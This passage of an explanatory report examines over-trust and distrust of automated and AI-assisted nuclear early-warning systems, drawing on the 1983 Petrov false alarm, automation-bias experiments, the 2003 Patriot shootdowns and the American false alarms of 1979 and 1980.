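# Over-trust and skepticism toward AI in nuclear early warning and command

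## What happened when Stanislav Petrov doubted a missile warning in 1983?

Nuclear early warning uses satellites, radars, computers and people to detect and report a possible missile attack. These reports feed into nuclear command and control, which consists of the people, procedures and communications leaders use to decide on nuclear use and send orders. Both have used automation since the Cold War, and nuclear-armed states may now add more artificial intelligence (AI). Researchers disagree about how officers and leaders will respond. Some worry mainly that people will believe a false alarm because a machine produced it. Others also worry that people will dismiss a true or useful warning because they distrust the machine.

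*A Stable Nuclear Future* (Horowitz, Scharre and Velez-Green, 2019), an American study of automation and nuclear stability, calls a Soviet false alarm of September 1983 the most famous near-accident involving automation. By "automated" it mostly means software that follows rules written by people, which nuclear forces have used for decades, rather than recent machine learning. But the officer on duty that night, Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov, faced the problem that worries researchers now. A computer had given an alarm its highest reliability rating, and he had a few minutes to decide whether to accept it.

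### How a warning reaches a leader

Warning satellites detect the infrared light from a missile's hot exhaust. Ground radars detect the warheads later, once they rise above the horizon. Computers separate these signals from background noise and raise an alarm if a signal passes their tests. In the Soviet Union in 1983, a duty officer at the satellite control center assessed the alarm and telephoned the warning system's headquarters. Headquarters reported to the General Staff, the top military command, which would consult the Soviet leader, Yuri Andropov, about retaliation. The journalist David Hoffman describes this chain, and Chatham House, a London policy institute, relies on his description in its case study of the incident.

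Every link in the chain takes time. Forden, Podvig and Postol (2000) estimate in *False alarm, nuclear danger* that radars gave Soviet leaders at most 15 minutes of warning, and that the new satellites might extend this to 30. The shortage of time matters most under launch on warning, a posture that allows retaliation after sensors detect an attack but before the warheads land. A state that is sure it could retaliate after absorbing a nuclear attack, known as a second-strike capability, has less reason to hurry. Launch on warning remains possible today because US land-based missiles can launch within minutes of an order, as Page Stoutland notes in Boulanin's *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on Strategic Stability and Nuclear Risk* (2019), a volume from the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI).

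A false positive is a warning of an attack that is not happening, and a false negative is a failure to warn of one that is. Automation bias is the tendency to accept what an automated system reports, or to miss what it fails to report, despite contrary evidence. Psychologists have produced it in flight simulators. Over-trust is relying on a system more than its reliability in the situation warrants. Under-trust, or a trust gap, is unwillingness to use or believe a machine even where it outperforms people. Calibrated trust is reliance that matches the system's reliability in the situation. A human in the loop is a person who must act before the system's output has its effect, and it is less clear than it seems whether Petrov was one.

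### The night of 26 September 1983

The alarm came in a tense year. In March, President Ronald Reagan had called the Soviet Union an "evil empire" and announced a space-based missile-defense program. On 1 September, Soviet forces shot down a Korean airliner that had strayed into their airspace, killing all 269 people aboard. Soviet intelligence was already running Operation RYaN, a search for signs of an American first strike. The CIA study *A Cold War Conundrum* (1997) concludes that the Soviet war scare was genuine.

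Petrov, a 44-year-old engineer standing in for a sick colleague, commanded the shift at Serpukhov-15, a bunker near Moscow that received data from the Oko ("eye") warning satellites. His main job was improving Oko's software, and he had written the emergency protocol himself, according to a 2004 interview in the Sun Journal. Some 80 technicians and 40 officers worked below his desk.

Nine Oko satellites took turns watching the American missile fields from long elliptical orbits. They viewed the fields at a grazing angle so that the atmosphere would absorb most of the stray sunlight. Shortly after midnight, the satellite on watch, Cosmos 1382, was nearly 32,000 kilometers up, and Malmstrom Air Force Base in Montana lay on a line between it and the sun. Forden and colleagues think that high clouds over Malmstrom then reflected sunlight toward the satellite. Light reflected at that height passes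 through little atmosphere, and near the equinox the sun, the clouds and the satellite could line up almost exactly. The infrared sensors would have received a glare much like a missile's exhaust.

A siren went off in the bunker and a red screen lit up with the word "launch". Petrov told the BBC (*Stanislav Petrov*, 2013) that he sat still for a few seconds, staring at it. A minute later the siren sounded for a second missile, then a third, fourth and fifth, and the display changed to "missile strike". People jumped up from their desks. Petrov shouted into an intercom that they should sit down and work.

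Petrov had little to check the alarm against. Readings from other Oko satellites matched it, according to Chatham House, while poor weather ruled out a visual check. A separate group of operators told him that they had registered no missiles, but the protocol treated them as a support service and required him to go by the computer readouts. He telephoned to report a malfunction. He had reached his judgment less than five minutes after the alarm began, according to a note printed with *Colonel Petrov's Good Judgment* (2001), a reprint of the article by Forden and colleagues. He told the BBC that 23 minutes passed before he could be sure that nothing had happened.

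A military panel investigated and found many other faults in Oko. Russia Matters' *Nuclear Near Miss* (2018) recounts that Petrov's commander, Yuri Votintsev, praised him at first. The investigators then pressed Petrov about the logbook, which he had not filled in during the alarm. He was reprimanded for the omission and believed the investigators wanted a scapegoat. The affair stayed secret until Votintsev disclosed it in the 1990s.

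Forden and colleagues called sunlight on clouds a guess at the cause, though later accounts usually treat it as established. The Soviet Union's next steps fit this explanation well. In 1984 it apparently began to keep a backup satellite in geostationary orbit so that it could see the missile fields from two very different angles, and programmers changed the software to filter out such reflections. But if other Oko satellites really did show the same launches, a glare that depended on the exact position of Cosmos 1382 would not explain their readings.

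Sources also disagree on smaller details. The alarm had passed 28 or 29 checks according to the BBC interview, and "more than 30" according to South China Morning Post's *No Hollywood ending for the man who saved the world*. Estimates of the time available run from eight to 15 minutes, partly because some writers mean the time Petrov had to decide and others the time the Kremlin had. The more important disagreement is over what Petrov did. In his own interviews, he consistently said that he called his superiors and told them the alarm was false, so the popular picture of an officer who kept silent is probably wrong. But the BBC article opens by saying that he decided not to report the launches, and Forden and colleagues write that he took no action.

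It is also uncertain whether the General Staff already knew about the alerts. Forden and colleagues thought it possible that the alerts went up automatically, because Petrov recalled the staff calling him for information. Russia Matters states this as fact. In a Russian interview quoted in the SIPRI volume, Petrov said that the main computer would not ask him what to do, because its builders wanted nobody to be able to interfere. If the alerts did go up automatically, he was not strictly a human in the loop, since his role was to tell his superiors how to interpret an alarm that had already reached them.

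### Why Petrov doubted the alarm

Petrov's main reason for doubting the warning was the number of missiles, according to Physics Today's *Nuclear false alarm* (2016). His briefings had taught him to expect an American attack with hundreds of missiles, and five made no sense as an opening strike. This reasoning depended on an assumption about American war plans that the satellite data could not confirm, and it would have misled him if the United States had begun with a small strike.

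He also knew the system. Oko had gone into service in late 1982 before it was fully ready, and Petrov had spent several weeks debugging its main computer. This made him suspicious of the alarm's highest rating, which should have reassured him. An alarm had to pass every check to get that rating, and he doubted that any could under that night's conditions. Yet he also told TIME in 2015 that he and his colleagues had built Oko "to rule out the possibility of false alarms", and a less experienced officer might well have trusted the alarm for that reason.

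Several accounts list the lack of confirmation from other sensors among Petrov's reasons for doubting the warning. *I realized that I had to make some kind of decision*, an interview with the Associated Press published in The Times of Israel, cites the fact that ground radar could not confirm a launch. This is weaker evidence than it sounds because Forden and colleagues estimate that radar would have detected the warheads about 15 minutes after the satellites detected the launches, and Petrov decided in under five. At that point the radars would have shown nothing whether or not missiles were coming. The lack of radar detections became informative only after he had decided, while he was waiting.

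Petrov was left with intuition, which he described as "a funny feeling in my gut". In its discussion of nuclear decisions, Chatham House notes that experts tend to have better intuitions than laypeople because they recognize patterns from experience, and Petrov had experience with this warning system. It also warns that not every intuition comes from expertise, and that people acting on intuition usually cannot explain it.

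None of this made Petrov certain. He repeatedly put the odds at about 50/50, and in 2004 he said he had been "not even close to 100 percent" sure. He nonetheless told his superiors in a firm voice that there was no attack, and kept his doubt to himself.

Petrov gave all of these reasons in interviews years later, when he knew he had been right, and his emphasis changed from interview to interview. The interviews are good evidence of what he considered that night, but they don't reliably show which reason was decisive.

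### Did he prevent a nuclear war?

According to the BBC article, Soviet protocol called for retaliation, and in the climate of 1983 a strike "would have been almost certain". Petr Topychkanov, who wrote the chapter on Russia in the SIPRI volume, describes a more limited role for Petrov, who had to interpret the data on his screen and report to his commanders but was not responsible for deciding whether to launch. Oko was also only one of several sources of information about a possible attack, and it later emerged that none of the others supported its alarm.

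In January 2006, when an American citizens' group honored Petrov in New York, Russia's mission to the United Nations said in a press release that neither the Soviet Union nor the United States could have decided on nuclear use, or even considered it, on data from a single system. Confirmation had to come from several sources, such as radars, satellites and intelligence reports. A government has obvious reasons to say this about its own weapons, but Pavel Podvig, a senior researcher at the UN Institute for Disarmament Research who co-wrote the 2000 article, independently reaches much the same conclusion. He told Korducki (2025), in *The Man Who Helped Avert Nuclear Armageddon*, that "nobody would've launched anything based on that information". In his account, several command centers stood above Petrov's, and the leadership would at most have issued a preliminary command, which made it possible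 to transmit a launch order. They would have waited for nuclear explosions on Soviet soil before giving the launch order itself.

So the answer depends largely on Soviet posture, and specialists disagree about what that was. Podvig holds that the Soviet Union planned to ride out an attack, or at most to launch while one was landing, and Chatham House also believes that the posture was launch under attack. Topychkanov writes that launch on warning was the main principle until the end of the Cold War, because Soviet planners doubted that their arsenal would survive an American strike. In his view, operators would have had almost no time to double-check, and there was a high risk that a false alarm would lead to a mistaken order.

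The American nuclear analyst Bruce Blair argued that formal procedure mattered less in 1983 than the state of the whole Soviet system, which expected an attack and was set to retaliate quickly. If leaders had been told that missiles were on the way and had a couple of minutes to decide, he argued, they would have chosen to strike back. His argument does not establish that they would have launched, but it shows why a wrong report from Petrov could have been dangerous even with several layers above him. The duty officer's confirmation would have reached men who already feared a surprise attack, some ten minutes before the radars could contradict it. Even a preliminary command would have brought Soviet forces closer to launch at a very bad moment.

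The claim that Petrov saved the world therefore goes beyond the evidence. He corrected a false warning before anyone above him had to act on it. Podvig rejects the legend but still thinks this took courage in a service so proud of its computers. How much danger Petrov removed depends on what his superiors would have done, which nobody can now establish.

### What one case can show

Horowitz and colleagues read the incident as a case in which an officer "did not fall victim to automation bias", even though the siren and flashing screen could have made such bias worse. Their reading is fair, but the incident shows only that a person can reject an alarm with the highest rating, under great pressure and within minutes, not that most people would. Petrov thought that his colleagues, professional soldiers without his civilian education, would have reported an attack.

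Petrov doubted a particular system whose faults he knew, which is closer to calibrated trust than to a trust gap, so the case doesn't support distrust of machines in general either. False alarms were also fairly common, according to Podvig, and the United States had serious ones in 1979 and 1980, so experience gave an officer reason to doubt any given alarm. But at odds of 50/50, Petrov could easily have been wrong, and that would not have made his reasoning worse. We can't tell from a single night how often such doubt would be right. The wider record is lopsided too, because every warning of a nuclear missile attack so far has been false and no duty officer has had the chance to dismiss a true one.

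## Why might a future officer believe a false warning?

The warning system that Stanislav Petrov doubted was new and unfinished, and he knew it well. An officer who inherits a system that has worked well for twenty years would have less reason to doubt it. Michael Horowitz, a political scientist at the University of Pennsylvania, and his colleagues expect trust in a military machine to change over time in roughly this way. Horowitz presented the argument in March 2020 to the academic alliance of US Strategic Command, which operates American nuclear forces.

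Before a system enters service, the argument goes, enthusiasm raises expectations beyond what it can do. Early failures then disappoint its users, who come to think it less effective than it is. In this trust gap, they may refuse to adopt the system or may use it badly. Horowitz's example is the American ground controllers who direct aircraft to their targets, many of whom were reluctant to rely on drones. Meanwhile the system improves, and users slowly notice. After enough successes, they come to think it more effective than it is and surrender their own judgment to it. Horowitz and Kahn (2023) describe the same cycle in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* and compare it to the "hype cycle" that the consultancy Gartner uses for new products.

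The curve is a theory unsupported by measurements, and it does not specify how long each stage lasts. But it explains why the same force could distrust a warning system in its first years and over-trust it later. If it is right, the officers' present caution is weak evidence of how their successors will behave.

### Success in peacetime

A warning system almost always correctly reports that nobody is attacking. Its users see how often it raises a false alarm, but never whether it would recognize a real attack.

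An officer may believe a false warning because the system has rarely, if ever, given one before. Suppose, for illustration, that a system detects every attack, that a real attack comes on one night in a million, and that the system raises a false alarm on one night in 10,000. That is about one false alarm every 27 years, so most officers would finish their careers without seeing one. They would have good reason to think the system reliable, but they would still be wrong to believe an alarm, because false alarms would outnumber true ones by 100 to one.

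There are no data on real preemptive nuclear attacks, because no state has ever launched one against a nuclear-armed opponent. Engineers can record a missile's heat during test launches, but not how a large attack would look to a whole warning network during a crisis, when the enemy may be jamming sensors and both sides are moving their forces. The lack of data matters more for machine learning, which finds patterns in examples, than for older systems that follow written rules. The chapter on machine learning in Boulanin's SIPRI volume warns that some weapon applications have no recorded data to learn from. Developers can produce data by simulation, but such data cannot go beyond the simulation model. A high score on simulated attacks would therefore show mainly that the software's results match its designers' assumptions about what an attack looks like.

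### Two routes to disaster

In his chapter of the SIPRI volume, Horowitz describes two ways a repeat of 1983 could escalate. A state might automate early warning completely, leaving no human to stop a false alarm. Or an officer might still be on duty but trust the algorithm and report an attack.

Horowitz calls both routes unlikely. He doubts that any country would cut people entirely out of early warning, and he thinks well-functioning algorithms could detect an attack sooner and give leaders more time. But he considers automation bias a real risk because of the psychological research. In line with his theory of trust, he argues that repeated success gives people a false sense of security until they stop questioning the machine, even when an unbiased person might see the error.

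John Borrie, a researcher at the UN Institute for Disarmament Research, raises a related worry in the same volume. He admires Petrov's "healthy scepticism" and asks whether it would survive in a generation that takes reliable smartphones, virtual assistants and self-driving features for granted. He notes that some experts think it would not, but he offers no test of this. Officers who trust their phones won't necessarily trust a missile-warning console, especially if their training covers the console's past failures.

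Borrie also describes the danger that officers will follow procedure whatever they believe. He quotes David Hoffman's account of the officers in Dead Hand, a Soviet system for ensuring retaliation if an attack cut off the leadership. Hoffman calls such an officer "just another cog in an automatic, regimented system", since someone who has drilled a checklist many times would probably follow it. Similarly, an early-warning officer with private doubts might pass on a false alarm because the procedure does not allow for doubt.

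### Experiments on following a machine

The first study Horowitz cites, *Does automation bias decision-making?* (Skitka, Mosier and Burdick, 1999), compared people's errors in a simulated flight task with and without a computer that monitored the aircraft and recommended actions. According to Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics Blindly Following the Computer* (2000), 80 student volunteers used a basic simulator, half of them with the computer's help. The computer was very reliable but not perfect. The students who had only their instruments outperformed those who also had the computer.

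Psychologists call it an error of omission when a person misses a problem that an automated aid did not report, and an error of commission when a person follows the aid's wrong advice. An officer who accepted a false missile warning against the evidence would be making an error of commission. A related report, *Automation*, compared the same events with and without an aid and found that the aid itself, rather than a general tendency toward complacency, caused the omission errors. The aid modestly improved performance on the other events, which were the majority and on which it did not fail.

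Professional experience does not remove the problem. Mosier, Skitka and Heers tested pilots used to computerized cockpits. Telling pilots that they would be accountable made no significant difference, but those who felt accountable regardless double-checked the automation more and made fewer errors. Feeling accountable may have made them more careful, or careful pilots may be more likely to feel accountable. Pilots were also likely to "remember" seeing expected cues that had never appeared. This is worrying for nuclear warning, because a duty officer whose commander asks what else confirms the alarm could make the same mistake.

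In another experiment, Skitka, Mosier and Burdick found that two-person crews were as likely as people working alone to follow a wrong instruction or miss a problem that the machine had not flagged. Training focused on automation bias made participants less likely to follow wrong instructions, but no less likely to miss unflagged problems. This suggests that officers can learn to question false alarms.

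Some direct evidence also supports the theory that success breeds over-trust. A 2016 review by David Lyell and Enrico Coiera found that people made significantly more automation-bias errors with an aid that was constantly accurate than with one whose accuracy varied. Seeing an aid fail occasionally seems to keep users alert.

### When people abandon the machine

Visible failures can keep people alert, but they can also make people reject a model that outperforms a human. In several experiments for their 2015 paper *Algorithm Aversion*, Berkeley Dietvorst, Joseph Simmons and Cade Massey asked participants to forecast how well business students would do and to choose whether to tie their pay to a statistical model's forecasts or to human ones. People who had watched the model at work were less likely to choose it, even when they had seen it outperform the human forecaster. They lost confidence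 in the model faster than in a person who made similar mistakes.

This result suggests that trust does not always grow with time. A false alarm could quickly return a trusted warning system to the trust gap, even if its overall record is good. But the forecasters saw the model's mistakes repeatedly and soon after making their own predictions. A warning officer may not see a mistake for decades, and the first could come during the one crisis in which it matters.

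Horowitz and Kahn looked for both tendencies in a military setting by surveying 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, Russia and China. Participants had seven or ten seconds to identify an aircraft as friendly or hostile. In most rounds, they then received advice from an AI or a human analyst and could change their answer. Among people who got AI advice, the probability of changing an answer was 20 percent for those with the least knowledge and experience of AI, 25 percent for those with a moderate amount, and 16 percent for those with the most.

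Horowitz and Kahn interpret the peak as the overconfidence of beginners, who know enough to be impressed by AI but too little to see its limits. The rates at which people changed their answers do not show this alone, because they include changes toward both right and wrong answers. Someone who changes answers 16 percent of the time relies on the machine less than someone who does so 25 percent of the time, but not necessarily better. There is stronger evidence that, among participants with little confidence in their own ability, those with more AI background tended to make better changes. The share of changes that were correct in this group rose from about 50 percent to nearly 70 percent as AI background increased.

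### Cadets and civilians

In the most relevant recent experiment, *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026), Kahn, Horowitz and Resnick Samotin gave the aircraft task to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy, in May 2025. They compared the cadets with 702 people from the earlier 2022 survey who were also 25 or younger and had attended university. They compared errors only on the easier rounds, in which a careful participant could check the AI's advice against the picture.

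| Measure | West Point cadets | Civilians |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers in practice rounds | 77% | 52% |
| Followed wrong AI advice, share of all rounds analyzed | 3.9% | 9.0% |
| Followed wrong AI advice, estimate for wrong-advice rounds only | 8.3% | 18.2% |
| Did not follow right AI advice, share of all rounds analyzed | 44.4% | 45.1% |

The cadets were less than half as likely as the civilians to follow the machine into an error. Kahn and colleagues suggest that military education and familiarity with AI may explain the difference, but acknowledge that they cannot prove it. Skill at the task could also explain it. A practice score of 52 percent is about what guessing would produce with two possible answers, and people who are guessing have good reason to take advice. The difference remained after a statistical adjustment for practice scores, so skill probably does not explain all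 of it.

The experiment is reasonable evidence about over-trust but weak evidence about under-trust. Kahn and colleagues conclude that both groups rejected right advice far more often than they accepted wrong advice, which they interpret as algorithm aversion. They describe the analysis as covering cases in which the AI contradicted the participant's first answer. But it includes 516 cadet rounds, close to the 524 or so expected if they had counted every easy round with AI advice. If they did count every such round, many of the people who "rejected" right advice had already given the right answer and had nothing to change. Kahn and colleagues also warn that their measure cannot separate distrust from confidence in one's first answer.

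It also bears on Borrie's question about the smartphone generation. Among the young civilians, those who agreed that AI is more accurate than humans outnumbered those who disagreed by 27 percentage points. Among the cadets, slightly more disagreed than agreed. The cadets were more enthusiastic than the civilians about AI's benefits and also more worried about its dangers, so growing up with reliable devices had not made the cadets credulous.

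Cadets changed their answers in 8.5 percent of cases when they were told that their adviser, human or AI, had undergone extensive testing, and in 4.6 percent when they were told testing was still under way. Kahn and colleagues see this as a sign of well-calibrated trust, as it would be in ordinary life. In the experiment, however, the advice was right or wrong at random, whatever the label, so the cadets were responding to a description rather than to any difference in reliability. A nuclear warning system would come with the strongest possible assurances about its testing, and those assurances might not hold in the situation the officer was facing.

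### The Patriot shootdowns

During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, American crews operating Patriot, a ground-based system for shooting down aircraft and missiles, accidentally destroyed two allied aircraft. They shot down a British Tornado in March and a US Navy F/A-18 in April, killing three airmen. Patriot's computer had misclassified the Tornado as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars, and the F/A-18 as a ballistic missile.

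Horowitz and colleagues list the shootdowns as an example of automation bias. SIPRI's 2020 report, *Artificial Intelligence, Strategic Stability and Nuclear Risk*, cites them in connection with the out-of-the-loop problem, which is an operator's inability to understand a situation in time after leaving the work to automation. A crew with automation bias has evidence against the computer's classification but gives that evidence too little weight, while a crew that is out of the loop has lost track of the situation and has no independent view to compare with the computer's. Teaching operators to doubt the machine would help with automation bias but would do little for the out-of-the-loop problem, because a doubtful operator would still not know what was in the sky.

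The British Ministry of Defence's summary of its inquiry into the Tornado shootdown gives some support to both explanations. The crew had about a minute to decide whether to fire. Their training had focused on recognizing threats in general and less on identifying false alarms, which is consistent with over-trust. But their battery also lacked communications that would have given it a wider picture of the air traffic, and the system that identifies friendly aircraft had failed to identify the Tornado. The crew therefore had little evidence to weigh against the computer. In 2005 the Defense Science Board, a panel that advises the Pentagon, found that Patriot's operation was largely automatic and that the Army had trained operators to trust the software.

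Horowitz and Kahn later described the accidents better than either label does, as a complicated cascade of human and machine failures. It began with an error in an automated aid and continued because established practice favored the automatic settings. On this account, much of the over-trust was the Army's. Kahn and colleagues make the general point that if personnel trust an algorithm more than its accuracy warrants because they are following procedure, the fault lies with senior decisions, not operator bias. An experiment on individuals would not detect this kind of over-trust.

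### VRYAN and the leaders' fears

Over-trust can also build up over months, at levels of command well above the duty officer. Operation RYaN, the Soviet search for signs of a first strike, centered on a computer program often called VRYAN, from the Russian words for a surprise nuclear missile attack. A 1990 review by the US President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board describes a model with some 40,000 weighted elements. It scored Soviet power against American power, which it fixed at 100. A Soviet score below 40 would mean dangerous inferiority.

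Such a score looked precise, but it depended on the judgments of Soviet officials, who had chosen what to count and how heavily to weigh it, and who already feared an attack. Intelligence collection was similarly slanted. Moscow told KGB officers abroad to look for signs of war preparations, such as lights burning late in government offices. Oleg Gordievsky, a KGB officer in London who was secretly working for Britain, later recounted that colleagues sent in alarming reports they did not believe because Moscow had asked for them. The reports then seemed to confirm the fear that had prompted the request. More accurate arithmetic would not have corrected this, and using a computer may have made the result look more objective than it was.

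VRYAN did not lead to an attack, and it is hard to say how much the program added to a fear that Soviet leaders would have had anyway. But the program does show a weakness in the idea that a human can simply overrule a bad warning. Petrov's expectations about an American attack gave him reason to doubt the alarm. A leader who had spent months reading that the danger was growing would have found the same alarm easier to believe.

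### From test subjects to nuclear officers

None of these experiments tested how a serving nuclear warning officer responds to an alarm. The students in the 1999 experiment were new to their task and risked nothing by getting it wrong. Horowitz and Kahn argued that civilians were a fair substitute for military personnel because there was no reason to expect the two groups to identify aircraft differently. The cadets' much lower error rate counts against that assumption. But the cadets were volunteers from an introductory international relations course who received a small amount of course credit, and they did not have years of experience with the machine. They also saw ten aircraft in a few minutes, whereas a warning officer may face one serious alarm in a career.

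Specialized training and the grave consequences of a mistake should make a nuclear officer more careful than a student. But long experience with a machine that has never failed could make the officer less careful, and no short experiment can reproduce that experience.

The Patriot crews resemble nuclear officers more closely in their training, their equipment and the time they had to decide. But they could fire their own weapons, and they were defending themselves in a war that had already begun. A warning officer usually passes an assessment to someone else, in peacetime, when an attack seems improbable. In a severe crisis the two situations would be more alike, because the officer would also be expecting missiles.

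## Do cross-checks and military caution protect against over-trust?

An officer who believes a false warning cannot start a war alone. Other officers assess the same alarm, other sensors can detect the same missiles, and armed forces have their own reasons to be careful with machines they do not fully control. At SIPRI workshops in Stockholm and New York, specialists discussing "a new Petrov incident" disagreed about how well these protections would work.

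*Artificial Intelligence, Strategic Stability and Nuclear Risk* (Boulanin, Saalman and colleagues, 2020) describes a scenario in which an early-warning system based on machine learning wrongly reports an attack and commanders have minutes to decide whether to launch. Some participants expected operators to over-trust such a system. Because it would detect missiles better than today's rule-based software, operators might see no need to verify its reports.

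A Russian expert replied that "Petrov incidents actually happen all the time" and that states with weapons on alert have designed their procedures with them in mind. These states would not authorize a launch on information from one system, or even one type of system. The report cites the Russian press release on Petrov's award for this claim. If they used machine learning, they would probably combine several systems with different algorithms and training data.

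Other participants doubted that every state would be so careful. They feared that an insecure or poorer state, usually North Korea in their examples, would adopt machine learning too early. But an incident there, or in India or Pakistan, seemed unlikely outside a deep crisis, because these states reportedly had neither early-warning systems nor weapons deployed for immediate use. Another objection was that people will find it harder to tell a real alarm from a malfunction or a cyberattack as warning systems become more complex.

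Boulanin and colleagues report these views without choosing between them. They find it hard to imagine AI alone triggering nuclear use, and think that political tension, poor communication and unclear signals would matter at least as much. This is plausible, but it doesn't show whether officers would catch a false alarm during a crisis.

### The American false alarms of 1979 and 1980

American records offer a better test of cross-checking. Hart and Goldwater (1980) investigated several false alarms for the Senate in *Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System*. The American system checked its heat-sensing satellites against ground radars, which respond to a different physical effect, so sunlight on clouds that might fool a satellite would give a radar nothing to track.

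The resulting data went to four command posts, including NORAD, the joint US-Canadian warning command in Colorado; Strategic Air Command (SAC), which ran the bombers; and the Pentagon's command center. Officers at these posts conferred whenever a signal needed explaining. In 1979 they held 1,544 routine conferences and 78 more about possible threats to North America. The Russian expert's remark therefore fits the American system too. Officers sorted out doubtful signals every day, which probably kept them alert. A more accurate detector would give them less of this practice.

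If a threat seemed possible, officers called a threat assessment conference, which brought in more senior commanders. They did so four times between January 1979 and the senators' report in October 1980. They had never called the highest-level conference, which would have included the president.

| Date | Cause of the alarm | Had sensors detected a real object? |
|---|---|---|
| 3 October 1979 | A radar picked up a rocket body falling out of orbit, and the system reported a missile launch | Yes, but not a missile |
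| 9 November 1979 | Simulated attack data entered NORAD's live warning system | No |
| 15 March 1980 | Soviet forces fired four submarine missiles in training, and the projected path of one looked unusual | Yes, real missiles |
| 3 June 1980 | A faulty chip put false missile counts into NORAD's messages | No |

The November alarm was the most convincing. NORAD's screens showed a mass attack, including more than 200 submarine-launched missiles, and its computers automatically sent the warning to other command centers. *A Nuclear False Alarm that Looked Exactly Like the Real Thing* (Wright, 2015) notes that the alarm therefore did not look like a local glitch.

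Defense Secretary Harold Brown wrote that officers at SAC and the Pentagon noticed anomalies within 60 seconds because they received some sensor data directly (forwarded by White House military assistant William Odom (1979), in *NORAD False Alarm*). NORAD's staff began to see inconsistencies after about a minute. The satellites and radars were working normally but showed no missiles. Brown wrote that officers conclusively judged the attack false in under six minutes, while the Air Force Historical Foundation's *November 9, 1979* gives eight minutes.

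Accounts also differ on how far the alert spread. Boulanin and colleagues write that the land-based missile force received a preliminary warning, but Brown told President Jimmy Carter that nobody had ordered any US nuclear force to a higher alert. Both could be true if missile crews received a warning but no order. According to the National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012), a collection of declassified records, ten fighters took off, and the president's emergency command aircraft took off without the president aboard.

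The June alarm was cruder. NORAD constantly tested its lines to the other command posts by sending messages in the format of a real warning, with zeros for the number of missiles. The faulty chip replaced some of the zeros with twos. Officers at all the command posts rejected the data within minutes because the sensors showed nothing, the numbers followed no pattern that an attack would produce, and different posts were receiving different numbers. They were lucky that the fault was so erratic. In November the false data had been realistic, and the direct lines from the sensors had mattered more.

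One of these alarms nearly reached Carter. Robert Gates, a former CIA director, recounts that Odom woke the national security adviser, Zbigniew Brzezinski, at three in the morning to report some 250 Soviet missiles. Brzezinski was convinced the United States had to hit back, but he waited for confirmation. Odom called again and reported 2,200 missiles. Brzezinski was a minute away from calling the president when Odom called a third time to say that other warning systems showed no launches.

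The National Security Archive's 2012 account dates these calls to November 1979, while John Borrie's chapter in Boulanin's earlier SIPRI volume dates them to June 1980. Gates mentions an exercise tape, which suggests November, but the hour and the number fit June better, because the June alarm began at 2:26 a.m. and its fault filled the messages with twos. If Borrie is right, Odom's second call probably didn't confirm the first, because both numbers came from the same faulty messages.

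### When agreement proves little

Cross-checks work well only if the systems fail for different reasons. In the earlier example, a system gives a false alarm on one night in 10,000, and a real attack comes on one night in a million. If a second system were just as reliable and its errors were unrelated, both would give a false alarm on the same night only once in 100 million nights, so about 99 percent of joint alarms would be real. But if just one false alarm in 100 had a cause that affected both systems, joint false alarms would be about as common as real attacks. An officer who saw both systems agree would then face roughly even odds that the attack was real, similar to the odds Petrov gave himself.

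The shared cause could be a common source of data. In 1980 the satellites and the coastal radars for submarine missiles reported to all four command posts, but the other radars reported only to NORAD, so the other posts depended on NORAD's computers for that information. With machine learning, the shared cause could also be the training data. Horowitz (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability*, points out that developers would have to train warning algorithms on simulated attacks. Two algorithms with different designs could then learn the same wrong idea of what an attack looks like. Different data sets would help only if their simulations rested on different assumptions.

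Even when sensors correctly agree that missiles are flying, their agreement doesn't show that an attack is under way. The Soviet missiles detected in March 1980 were real. Odom (1980), in *Threat Assessment Conference Call on Missile Warning*, reported that launches from their site were not unusual, but that one missile seemed able to reach an area that included Alaska, Canada and the tip of Oregon. Scott Sagan, a political scientist at Stanford, argues that the false alarms could have ended worse if they had coincided with Soviet missile tests or a period of serious tension.

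Cross-checks may also take too long. The alarm of October 1979 made Odom "wonder how to use the remaining four or five minutes" before impact, according to the National Security Archive's *Colonel Odom's "Chilling" Four A.M. Phone Call*. A month later, officers needed about six minutes to reject the simulated attack, even with every sensor working. A missile from a nearby submarine could have landed before they finished. Hart and Goldwater add that such missiles could destroy many of the radars and command posts that the checks depended on.

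Short warning times also encourage officers to act before checking. On 3 June, SAC's bomber crews started their engines even though NORAD had no sign of a launch. The Pacific Command's airborne command post took off after NORAD's commander had confirmed there was no threat. The White House's *Another False Tactical Warning of a Missile Attack* (1980) records that on 6 June engineers trying to find the fault reproduced it, and some crews started their engines again.

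Hart and Goldwater call the engine starts prudent, because bombers on the ground are vulnerable and an attack would have required many more decisions. But precautions that protect one side's forces can alarm the other. After the November incident, the Soviet leader, Leonid Brezhnev, wrote to Carter that the false alert was "fraught with a tremendous danger". Reporters later asked whether Soviet officers might respond to an American alert and set off a chain reaction. A Pentagon official could say only that he hoped the Soviet safeguards were as good as the American ones.

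### Keeping warning, decision and launch apart

Borrie compares a nuclear command system to a dumbbell. One weight is detection and early warning, and the other is the machinery that carries out a launch order. Both are highly automated. The bar between them is the human work of assessing a warning and deciding what to do. Borrie worries that algorithms will spread so far into this work that an error in the warning system could reach the launch system without anyone having judged it independently. He cites Sagan and two other scholars of complex systems, Charles Perrow and Paul Bracken, who warn that hidden interactions between parts of a nuclear command system could be catastrophic.

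An expert at the SIPRI workshops similarly concluded that the people who manage early warning should not also authorize a launch. So did Hart and Goldwater in 1980. They found no one who disagreed but little or no formal study of the question, and they called the conclusion intuitive.

The June alarm partly supports the idea that cross-checks and military caution protect against over-trust. SAC, which had to save its bombers, reacted to its screens, while NORAD, which had to assess the threat, could contradict what those screens showed. But the fault lay in the equipment connecting the two commands, and NORAD could not see what it was sending to SAC until it added a display after the alarm.

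Separation also does little good if the people in the middle have no real chance to reassess the warning. Borrie cites Bruce Blair's argument that American missile crews following preset launch instructions are part of an automated system. An official who sees an algorithm's conclusion but not the sensor data behind it would be in much the same position.

### Insecure states and the Perimeter system

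Horowitz, Scharre and Velez-Green predicted in a 2019 study that states unsure of their second-strike capability would accept riskier automation. A government that fears losing its leaders or weapons in a surprise attack gains more from speed and guaranteed retaliation, so it may tolerate a greater risk of accidents.

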